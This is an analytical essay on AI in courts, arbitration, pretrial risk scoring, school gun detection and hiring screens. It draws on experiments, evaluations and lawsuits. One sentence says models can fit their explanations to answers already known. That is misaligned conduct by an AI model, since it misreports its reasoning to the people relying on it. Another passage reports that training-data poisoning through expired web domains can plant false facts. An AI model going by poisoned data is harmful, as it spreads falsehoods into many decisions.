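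In an experiment where judges and law students decided an appeal, the judges' decisions depended on sympathy and much less on precedent, while the students' depended on precedent and much less on sympathy. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the appeal to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not.

Posner and Saran also tried to make the model decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it to consider sympathy. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) is a summary that describes these attempts, drafted by the language model Claude and lightly edited by Posner and Saran. It concludes that formalism, the strict application of legal rules,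 is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. A few failed prompts don't support so strong a conclusion, because another prompt, more training or another model might give a different result.

The evidence on human judges is also limited. The 31 judges were split across four versions, so only about eight decided each one, and none had a real defendant in court.

Later experiments used newer models and a more technical question. Participants played a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. One version involved a rule, which prescribes the answer once the facts are known, as a speed limit does. The other involved a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, which leaves room to weigh several considerations. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no errors under either. The human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and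 occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

The zero error rate is impressive, but it covers only departures from the law, and the researchers acknowledge that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion the standard gives her. Federal judges also often have clerks prepare memos on technical points like this one, so the experiment may have understated how well they perform in practice.

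*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides broader evidence from six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, using short descriptions of cases in which following the rule conflicted with doing justice. The humans balanced the two. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. They became somewhat less formalist when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do, which is further reason to doubt that the trait is fixed, but they remained far more rigid than people.

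These models can reach a lenient result, but they did not decide for themselves how much weight to give leniency in a particular case. If a court used them, whoever wrote the instruction would settle that question once for thousands of cases, whereas judges now settle it case by case. Discretion would pass from the judges to that person, and the parties might never learn that the instruction existed.

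Some newer models may balance rules and discretion better. *JusticeAxis* (2026) tests for two opposite faults, applying rules too rigidly and using discretion without a legal basis. GPT-5.6 reached 89 percent accuracy, against 33 percent for Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model. But accuracy here means agreement with the benchmark's answers, and experienced judges disagree about the right balance.

### How consistent the models are

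Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) similarly found that humans disagreed on legal questions far more than models did, even across different model families, settings and prompts.

But models can be sensitive to wording. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each in 2,000 different phrasings, and the answers changed with the phrasing. The effect is presumably strongest in disputes where the law gives no clear answer. These are also more likely to reach an arbitrator, since parties tend to settle when both can see who would win.

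Lawyers have begun to adapt to the AI arbitrator. Dechert advises parties who use it to write with "AI readability" in mind, with clear headings, logically ordered exhibits and concise statements. Human arbitrators like clear headings too, but if the wording can change the verdict, a party whose lawyers have tested hundreds of phrasings has an advantage unrelated to the merits of its case. The Resolution Simulator might make such testing easier.

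### Consistency or discretion

People who favour formalist machines can say that the judges in the war-crimes experiment did their job badly, because they were swayed by the defendant's personality rather than by precedent. A decision that depends on sympathy also depends on how well the lawyer presents the client and which judge hears the case. Businesses benefit from consistency too. A contractor who knows that an arbitrator will enforce the approval clause as written can price the job accordingly and insist on a signature before the digging starts.

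The objection is that lawmakers cannot foresee every case when they write a rule. Suppose a rule gives people 30 days to appeal against an eviction, and a tenant files on day 31 because she was in hospital. Under a strict reading, her appeal fails. A judge may look for an exception, or count the 30 days from when she could first have acted. If judges never did this, the rule would cause harm that lawmakers did not intend.

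Posner leans towards this second view. In his lecture he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. In their summary of the 2025 experiment, he and Saran suggest that AI could be useful where strict application of rules is desirable and emotion might cloud judgement, though they doubt there are many such cases.

The comparison with students suggests, but does not prove, that judges are right to let sympathy count. Judges have more experience than students, but also more power and less supervision, so they may depart from precedent because they know better or because nobody stops them. Posner and Saran write that the answer may depend less on AI's progress than on old disputes about the nature of law. Whether sympathy is a merit or a bias is part of the argument about machines that cannot care.

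Posner attributes the models' formalism to their learning law from published opinions, in which judges justify their decisions by rules and precedents. A judge who was swayed by sympathy may leave that out of the opinion. Posner calls this account the "official story" of law, and a model that learns only the official story will treat it as the whole of judging. The AAA's software may have the same gap, since an award records the reasons an arbitrator gave the parties, which may not be all the reasons for her decision.

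A written opinion from a model is also weak evidence of how it reached its result. Posner counts this among the main obstacles to AI judges. A model can fit its explanation to an answer that is already known, as Meta's moderation models did. Human judges may give incomplete reasons too, but lawyers can question them at a hearing and hold them to what they wrote in earlier cases.

### Consent and appeal

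The construction firms have some choice between consistency and discretion. They can pick the AI arbitrator because they want a strict reading at a low price, or refuse it because their case depends on fairness. Their consent protects them before the decision, but they have fully delegated it only if they can also take it back afterwards, such as through an appeal.

| Forum | Before the decision | After the decision |
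|---|---|---|
| AAA's AI arbitrator | Both parties must opt in | The human arbitrator may change the draft, and a court can set aside the award on narrow grounds |
| Ordinary arbitration | Both parties agree to arbitrate | A court can set aside the award on narrow grounds |
| Public court | The claimant can force the defendant to take part | The loser can usually appeal to a higher court |

The grounds for setting aside an award are deliberately narrow, since a long appeal would defeat the purpose of a quick private decision. US courts can set aside an award if, for example, the arbitrator was corrupt or clearly biased, or exceeded her powers, but generally not for an ordinary mistake about the facts or the contract. If the software overlooks the subcontractor's emails and the arbitrator does not notice, the subcontractor may have no remedy. The human reviewer therefore has to catch most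 of the mistakes that an appeal could correct in a public court.

Reliance on AI may become a reason to challenge an award. Er expects losing parties to argue that the arbitrator improperly delegated a decision entrusted to a person. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision has already set aside an award for overreliance on AI. It asks how much reliance is too much and how anyone could detect overreliance without glaring errors such as invented cases. Parties who chose the AAA's system would find it harder to object merely because AI drafted the award. But they agreed to have a person review the draft, and they did not get that review if the arbitrator signed it without reading the file.

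Consent also has to be informed and reasonably free. Er wants institutions to disclose how far the AI is involved and what data they trained it on. Free consent may be harder to secure, because a large contractor could write AI arbitration into its standard contract, and a small subcontractor who needs the work would probably sign. Many American companies already put arbitration clauses in the terms that consumers and employees accept, often without reading them. The AAA currently describes participation in its system as voluntary and fully opt-in, but the opt-in would protect people very little if the AAA extended the system to consumer and employment disputes and accepted those clauses as consent.

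On the other hand, a cheap procedure can give people a choice they did not have. If the subcontractor has an even chance of winning $40,000, her claim is worth $20,000 on average. A full arbitration costing $15,000 would leave her an expected gain of only $5,000, before she counts her own time, so the claim is barely worthwhile to pursue. At $2,500, the expected gain rises to $17,500. A decision made mostly by software may give her more agency than a right to a human decision that costs too much to use.

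### Why a public court is different

A defendant in a public court has not agreed to be there, and the state can take his money or freedom if he loses. If a court replaced its judges with software, he would have no choice about using it, so nearly all of his protection would have to come from the right to appeal to a person.

How much the right to appeal to a human judge protects people depends on how many use it. Suppose a court decides 10,000 small claims with software and gets 5 percent wrong. If one in ten of the 500 wronged parties appeals, and human judges correct every error that reaches them, 450 wrong decisions stand. Doubling the appeal rate leaves 400. Cutting the software's error rate to 4.4 percent instead would have about the same effect. When few people appeal, the accuracy of the first decision matters far more than the availability of human review.

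A published court ruling can guide many later cases, while an arbitration award normally stays private and binds only the two parties. Higher courts sometimes narrow or overturn a precedent because its results have become intolerable. A judge who always follows precedent never does this. That would matter little in a trial court, which has to follow higher courts anyway, but it would be a serious loss in a supreme court. Posner adds that courts sit in a hierarchy, deal with other jurisdictions and respond to political and social pressure, all of which would be hard to reproduce in an artificial system. He expects AI to spread in private arbitration first.

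An AI judge's independence also depends on who controls the software. US federal judges hold office for life and the government cannot cut their pay, so that they can rule against it. A court's model would come from a company or from the government, and either may be a party to a case before the court. Coglianese, who writes about government agencies rather than courts, argues that automated systems pose less risk of corruption than thousands of officials do, provided that the systems' designers answer to the public. That condition is hard to meet if the designers work for a private company. Outsiders may also be able to interfere. At a panel that Harvard Law School reported on, one speaker cited research by Google staff which found that spending as little as $60 on expired web domains could plant a false fact in a model's training data. A planted falsehood could distort more cases than one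 bribed judge could, because it could affect every court that uses the model.

The most direct objection is that interpreting the law is a public power, which people should not hand to a machine even if it interprets the law well. Some judges and scholars hope that language models can supply objective evidence of what legal words mean to ordinary people. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) and Pruss and Allen's *Against AI Jurisprudence* both reject this approach. Pruss and Allen argue that its promise of objectivity is false. Someone still has to choose the model, phrase the question and decide what to do with the answer, and a judge who does these things is still using her discretion, but where the parties are less likely to notice it. Posner gives a more personal reason for leaving close calls to people: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

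Surveys suggest that most US federal judges already use AI in some way, as University of Chicago Law School reports. One appellate judge disclosed in his opinion that he had asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the question turned out not to decide the case. Two other federal judges admitted that AI had introduced errors into their orders, and adopted new policies, according to Feiner. Posner expects judges to rely on AI more and more without always acknowledging it. Unlike parties to an AAA case, who know that software wrote the draft and have agreed to it, a party in court may not know that the judge used AI. An appeal court that sees only the judge's signature cannot tell either.

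## Predicting who is dangerous

Judges, police officers and school officials often have to predict what a person will do, and software now makes some of those predictions for them. Some systems produce a risk score, which estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as reoffend. Others raise an alarm when a camera picks up something that looks like a gun. Both kinds look for something rare, so even a very good system's warnings can be wrong more often than its accuracy figures suggest.

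### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 500 people in a city of 100,000 are dangerous, and a system catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 475 dangerous people and misses 25. It also flags 995 of the other 99,500 people, so about two in three of the 1,470 people it flags are harmless.

Let p be the share of people who are dangerous, s the share of those people whom the system catches, and f the share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

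ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

With s at 95 percent and f at 1 percent, the answer depends heavily on p.

| Dangerous people per 100,000 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 950 | 83% |
| 500 | 475 | 995 | 32% |
| 50 | about 48 | about 1,000 | under 5% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the same two accuracy figures to a customer in any of these rows. Catching more of the dangerous people would barely raise the share of flagged people who are dangerous. Even if the system caught all 500 in the middle row, that share would be only a third. Halving the rate of false alarms instead, from 1 to 0.5 percent, would raise it to 49 percent.

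A human check can do more than either. If reviewers clear nine in ten of the harmless people and mistakenly clear one in twenty of the dangerous ones, they pass on about 450 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so 82 percent of the remaining flags are correct. But this only works if the reviewers have knowledge the software lacks. A person can often tell a phone from a pistol by looking closely at a picture, but looking at a defendant doesn't reveal whether he will miss a court date.

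The harm from wrongly flagging someone depends on what the flag leads to, which can range from an offer of job counselling that wastes an afternoon to an armed search that kills someone.

### Release before trial

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home, and on what conditions. The judge has to predict how the defendant will behave. Courts make millions of these decisions a year.

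Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that judges had at the hearing. In one simulation, following the algorithm's ranking could either cut crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing a court date, because New York City judges base these decisions on that risk (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*).

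The estimate was hard to make because the court learns whether a defendant will come back only if the judge releases him. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Researchers can't safely assume that a detained defendant would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have detained him for a reason that the record leaves out, such as a remark in court that he planned to leave the state. If they guess his behaviour wrongly, an algorithm could appear to beat the judge only because of that error.

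Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who are assigned cases more or less by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers know which of the lenient judge's 90 missed court dates. They can have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of those 90 for detention, count the missed court dates among the other 80, and compare that number with the count for the strict judge's 80. Researchers don't have to guess how detained people would have behaved, but the comparison covers only defendants whom lenient judges release. A simulation for the whole city still has to make assumptions about the rest.

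Later work supports the idea that some judges predict badly. Courthouse News reports an estimate by economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. This is a lower bound, so it doesn't show how many of the other judges predict well.

Neither finding shows what happens when a real judge sees a score. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a city in which the algorithm's ranking determined who went to jail. American courts generally give the score to a judge, who makes the decision and may ignore the score or follow it in the wrong cases.

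### The Dane County trial

Researchers tested this in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues first described the study in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), calling it the first field experiment of its kind. At a first hearing there, the judge chooses between cash bail, which the arrested person must deposit to go free, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

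A formula called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It does not use race or gender. A second formula combines the scores with other information, including how much misbehaviour the county will tolerate, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond. The researchers computed a recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge in only half of the cases, chosen at random.

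*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The following percentages are calculated from its counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge and formula disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

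Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but hardly changed how often the judge imposed cash bail. Of the 335 cases in which the judge saw a recommendation for cash bail, the judge did not impose it in 162, or 48 percent.

The judge disagreed with the formula in 30.1 percent of cases without having seen it, and overrode it in 24.5 percent of cases after seeing it. The 5.6-point difference is a better measure of the formula's influence than the override rate alone, which could be misread as the share of cases in which the judge resisted the formula. Most courts and companies that publish an override rate have no comparison group of decisions made without the formula.

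The judge made about the same proportion of wrong decisions with and without the recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if it imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it, or gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime.

They could establish this without knowing how people who faced cash bail would otherwise have behaved. Because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, both halves should contain about the same share of people who would behave well. Suppose each half has 800 such people. If the judge gives signature bonds to 620 of them in one half and 640 in the other, then 180 and 160 face unnecessary bail, a difference of 20. If the number were 700 instead of 800, the difference would still be 20.

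The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated a range of possible results. The judge saw no recommendation in 943 cases. In 195 of them, the judge gave a signature bond and the formula would have required cash, so the outcomes are on record. In another 89, the judge required cash and the formula would not have, so the outcomes are missing. If, for example, 150 of the 195 people behaved well, the formula would have imposed unnecessary bail on those 150. Even if all 89 of the others would also have behaved well, the assumption most favorable to the formula, it would still have produced 61 more unnecessary bail decisions than the judge.

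The real calculation is more detailed but gave a similar result. Used alone, the formula would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. The gap was especially large for non-white people, even though the formula did not use race as an input. Llama 3, a large language model given the same facts about each person, was also harsher than the judge.

The two studies compared different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the New York estimate. Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of people in jail fixed and asked which people should be there. The Dane County formula recommended cash bail in over a third of cases, compared with a quarter for the judge, so part of its poor performance came from the cutoff someone had chosen. The same scores with a higher cutoff might have produced better results. The New York algorithm also had more information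 and was trained to find complicated patterns, whereas the PSA is a simple formula.

The comparison also depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is relative to a missed court date or a new crime. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly preferable to the formula if an unnecessary bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime the threshold was 0.35, so the judge was clearly preferable even if a violent crime counts as 2.8 times as bad as an unnecessary bail. Below those thresholds, the data did not show which was better. The formula was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

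Data cannot determine how much risk justifies detaining someone. A judge who rejects a recommendation may think the prediction is wrong, or she may accept it and still think that a 20 percent risk of a missed hearing is too low to hold someone who cannot pay bail. A county that writes its tolerance for misbehaviour into a formula decides in advance, for every case, how much risk is acceptable. In Dane County, judges could still reject the formula's recommendation, and often did.

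The trial's evidence is limited because the 1,891 cases are only about 40 percent of those enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration of their method, not as the final result. Cash bail also differs from detention, since some people pay it and go home. But the finding fits the wider literature. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on whether risk scores predict well, whether they predict better than judges, and whether they change what judges do. He concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges who receive a score evidently keep most of their real authority, and merely showing them the score has not produced the large benefits that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated.

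### Chicago's list

A judge who receives a score has a specific question to answer at a hearing, but the Chicago Police Department gave its commanders much less guidance. In a 2013 pilot, it used a model to draw up the Strategic Subjects List, which named the 426 people the model rated most at risk of gun violence in a city of about 2.7 million. The department passed the names to local commanders, who were to intervene before any violence happened.

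Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, of the research institute RAND, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions Put Into Practice* (2016). They matched people on the list with people who weren't on it but whose records made them similarly likely to be, and compared the two groups' outcomes. They also checked whether murders in the city departed from their earlier trend.

People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a murder or shooting, and the citywide figures showed no effect either. But police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened. They write that it is unclear how police should use such predictions in the field.

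The finding about victims is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. If each of the 426 people on the list had a 2 percent chance of being shot in a year, which is a very high risk, only eight or nine would be shot. If the police prevented half of those shootings, there would be about four fewer victims, a difference that is easy to miss in a comparison of a few hundred people and too small to see in a large city's murder figures. The evaluation therefore cannot rule out a small benefit, but it is evidence against the hope that a short list of names would noticeably reduce gun violence.

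The arrests also have more than one possible explanation. The model may have identified people who did shoot others, in which case the extra arrests solved crimes. Or the police may have investigated listed people first and overlooked equally likely suspects who were not on the list. Arrest figures cannot distinguish between these explanations, because an arrest depends on where the police look as well as on what the suspect did. If a department then trained its next model on those arrests, the list would look accurate in the new data partly because officers had acted on it.

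This is less of a problem with missed court dates, since a defendant either turns up or doesn't. A defendant can also answer the prosecutor's claims about him at a bail hearing. But the police can put someone on a list without a hearing, and he may have no chance to object until an officer comes to his door.

### The alarm at Kenwood High School

A camera system that looks for guns should be easier to supervise, because a person can check its output against the picture. Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland bought such a system from Omnilert in 2023. Software examines images from the schools' existing cameras. If it finds what looks like a gun, Omnilert's staff check the image and may forward it to the district as an alert.

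According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's Department of School Safety then validates or cancels the alert, and calls the police only for validated alerts. Principals and other staff receive the messages "for awareness purposes".

On 20 October 2025, the software flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen as he waited with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice, eating Doritos. The table combines the district's timeline with details from the state inspector general's report and from a lawsuit the four pupils later filed.

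| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert goes to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the county police |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the image and cancel the alert, and a cancellation notice goes out |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
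| 7:21 p.m. | The police send officers, according to the lawsuit |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

So the reviewers had cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the police arrived. A later CBS News report, *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, puts the cancellation after the search, but this contradicts the district's timeline and the account in the lawsuit.

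*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the pupils' account of the police response. At least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They made all four kneel, and handcuffed and searched them. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another told the boys, who are Black, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

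### How a cancelled alert still brought the police

The principal had opened the alert on her phone. According to the Banner, a Baltimore news site, the inspector general found that she followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the picture. Someone who does this can easily miss the text message announcing a cancellation. The principal told investigators that she watched the video and tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

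The lawsuit alleges that she sent a screenshot of the original image to the school's officer, who forwarded it. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of Ars Technica's reporting, adds that she wrote the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, her doubt had been left out by the time officers were responding to a person "with a weapon". According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the pupils' lawyers also claim that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

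Just after the incident, the district's superintendent defended the process in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, saying that "humans have to verify" an alert before the police respond. Reviewers did check this alert and correctly rejected it in two minutes, so it would count as a successful correction in an override rate. But the reviewers controlled only the official route from the alert to the police. The principal, who had no role in validating alerts, could reach the police by contacting an officer she knew.

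It would be hard to close that second route completely, because a school that forbade its principal to call the police when she believed she was looking at a gun would be taking a serious risk. The problem was that the principal had an alarming picture but not the reviewers' judgement of it. Once the reviewers cancelled the alert, the district could have withdrawn the picture or marked it as cancelled.

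The software's confidence rating, 90 percent according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, may have made the picture more alarming. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that the inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of what the software flagged. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. Of every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four led to a necessary call. If the 90 percent rating were the chance of a real gun, nine in ten alerts with that rating would show one.

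Some of the other alerts showed replica guns or objects worth a closer look, so the software was not wrong about all of them. Highly rated alerts may also be right more often than average. But the rating seems to measure how much an object resembles a gun, which is little help in judging how likely a gun is outside a school after football practice. According to the inspector general, the position and angle of Allen's hand triggered this alert more than the bag did.

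Frequent false alarms make the reviewers hard to assess too. A reviewer who cancelled every forwarded alert without looking would be right more than 99 percent of the time, but would also cancel an alert about a real gun. The pupils' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. Across 165 schools, that is about one per school every two weeks.

### What changed afterwards

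The inspector general's November 2025 report recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing, and hold training twice a year. Investigators had heard that principals received training before the system went live, but found no attendance records to confirm it.

The district said it would adopt the recommendations, and it retrained administrators and police that November. Administrators with concerns about an alert must now contact the head of school safety or another senior official directly, and the police department said it would remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. These changes rely mostly on people remembering what to do. The app is the main exception, and whether it prevents the same mistake depends on how clearly it marks a cancelled alert.

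On 17 November 2026 the four pupils sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and police officers, among others. They want damages and an order stopping use of the system until the district has better training and verification. The court has not ruled on their allegations. After the incident, Omnilert said its system "operated as designed". After the pupils sued, it told WMAR-2 News that the incident should not have happened, that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", and that it was sorry for the fear the pupils and their families experienced.

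The inspector general found no bias in the software because it does not take race or gender into account. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part, and asked whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils. His question is about the people who used the software, whom the finding does not cover. Even a system that leaves out race can make errors that fall unevenly across racial groups, as the Dane County formula showed.

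### Missed guns and real ones

Defenders of gun detection can argue that false alarms are justified if the systems stop shootings, but Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) found little or no real-world evidence that they do. At Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, a 17-year-old killed another pupil while Omnilert's system was running. The company says he did not show the gun in view of the cameras that were checking for weapons. A pupil injured there sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that it had not adequately disclosed such limits.

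On the other side, Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district where an AI system identified six real firearms. Finding them would be a substantial benefit if the district would otherwise have missed them. Weighing that benefit also requires knowing how many false alarms the district had and what its police did about them.

An extra layer of reviewers does not always help. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, has its own analysts confirm every alert before it notifies a school or the police. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that its system still set off a lockdown at a middle school over a clarinet. The analysts had seen the image and passed it on, much as Omnilert's staff did with Allen's image.

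### How much room each design left for judgement

| | What the person receives | What the person can check | Who can act without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | A recommendation on bail | The file and what the defendant says, but not his future behaviour | Only the judge |
| Chicago | A list of names | Police records and local knowledge | Any officer with the list |
| Kenwood | A picture and an alert | Whether the object is a gun | Anyone who can reach the police |

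The Dane County judge faced a hard question but kept control of the decision. The Kenwood reviewers answered an easy question correctly but had no control over what others did with the picture. Chicago's commanders could do almost anything with the names, and as a result some officers probably fell back on ordinary detective work. More room for judgement therefore did not lead people to use the predictions better. Judgement helped most where a particular person had to decide a particular case and nobody could act until she had.

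The systems also differ in what they took away from people. Judges predicted misconduct long before risk scores existed, and detectives had their own ideas about who was dangerous. But no school employed people to watch thousands of camera feeds for guns, so Omnilert's software took no decision away from anyone. It created thousands of new situations in which somebody had to decide whether to send armed police to a school, and the pupils on camera had no say in those decisions.

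People can learn from mistakes only if they find out about them. The officers at Kenwood knew within minutes that there was no gun, and a year later the county is defending its procedures in court. A judge who detains someone who would have come back for trial does not find out. The defendant stays in jail and does not miss his court date, so the decision looks right.

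## Screening and interviewing job applicants

An employer that turns down a good applicant seldom learns of the mistake, just as a judge seldom learns that a detained defendant was harmless. Employers nevertheless use software at almost every step of hiring. More than 80 percent of US employers use some AI tool in hiring, according to a Reuters figure cited in WSOC-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

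### From advertisement to offer

An employer typically writes an advertisement, gathers applications, sets aside those that fail a basic requirement, ranks or reads the rest, interviews some applicants and makes an offer. Workday, a California company, sells software for several of these steps. More than 11,500 organisations use its products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Applicants have challenged three of its features in court. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with the advertisement, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people who might suit a new job.

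| Step | What software may do | What a person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Suggest past applicants | A recruiter can run her own search |
| Basic requirements | Reject people who give a certain answer on the form | The employer can change the rule |
| Ranking | Score each application against the advertisement | A recruiter can read the applications in any order |
| Cutoff | Hide or reject everyone below a certain score | Someone must open the hidden applications |
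| Interview | Ask the questions and record the answers | A recruiter can review the conversation |
| Offer | Recommend whom to choose | A recruiter or manager can choose someone else |

People whom a search like Fetch passes over have the least chance to object. They haven't applied for the new job, so they receive no rejection and don't know that the software assessed them.

### How a ranking becomes a rejection

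A recruiter who is given only a ranking still decides how far down the list to read. With 200 applications, she might stop at the fortieth, or carry on to the eightieth if the first 40 disappoint her. If somebody then sets the software to show only the top quarter, she sees 50. The fifty-first applicant no longer has a chance, even though they may have scored 71.3 when the fiftieth scored 71.4, a difference that probably means nothing.

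Some automatic rejections, though, apply a reason the employer chose. In a 2025 court filing, Workday gave the example of an employer that sets the software to reject anyone unwilling to move to where the job is. That employer can explain the reason to anyone who asks. An employer that rejects everyone scoring below 70 has chosen only the cutoff, while the reasons for each score come from the vendor's model. If the ranking, the cutoff and the rejection email were added as separate changes to the settings, nobody had to ask whether a score of 69 is a good enough reason to refuse someone a job.

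Survey results differ on how often this happens. The 2022 SHRM survey suggested that automatic filtering is common, but a 2024 Resume Builder survey found that only 21 percent of companies reject applicants without human review. Both could be right if a recruiter glances at the filtered names before the rejection emails go out, although that is a weak form of review.

In a study by Harvard Business School and Accenture, cited by Chief Talent Officer, 88 percent of employers said that qualified, highly skilled candidates had dropped out of their hiring process because they didn't match the exact criteria in the job description. In the SHRM survey, only 19 percent of organisations with such tools said they had overlooked or excluded qualified people. The questions were different, but the lower figure may also reflect how few employers check whether they have excluded qualified people.

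An employer could quickly check whether there are suitable applicants below a cutoff. If one in ten of them is suitable, an employer who reads 30 of their applications at random has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one who is. Workday says that every application remains available for its customers to review individually, so they could do this at any time.

### The case against Workday

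Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, lost his IT job around 2017. He has a finance degree and had worked in IT, finance and customer service. He then applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and received only rejections. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, one arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that no person had read his application. He sued Workday in February 2023.

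The surviving federal claims rest on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended it to. A screening tool that passed 20 percent of younger applicants and 10 percent of equally qualified older ones could fall under this doctrine. The plaintiff has to identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity.

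Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains Mobley's argument that Workday was liable as an agent, acting on behalf of the employers that had turned him down. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to go forward, but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the theory that Workday was an employment agency. Mobley said employers had delegated the traditional hiring task of rejecting applicants to Workday's tools. Mondaq's *A New Storm For Employers May Be Forming In The California Sunshine* quotes the order's description of software that was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth".

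Workday compares its product to Microsoft Word, which customers buy off the shelf and use as they please. The comparison works for the relocation rule, where the software only carries out an instruction. It works less well for a score, because a word processor doesn't recommend which letter to send. The agent theory also addresses OQ's problem with SCHUFA, because it allows applicants to sue the company that produces the score.

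Lin had to assume at this stage that Mobley's allegations were true, but Workday denies them. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, its spokesperson said that the tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Customers may well have formal authority over hiring, but how much of it they use depends on how many of them read the applications the software ranks lowest.

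### The age claims

On 16 May 2025 Lin let the claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, the federal law that protects workers aged 40 and over, proceed as a nationwide collective action. This is similar to a class action, except that people must opt in (Holland & Knight, 2025). Anyone who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 at the age of 40 or over could ask to join. Lin found that the applicants had one relevant thing in common, the alleged use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

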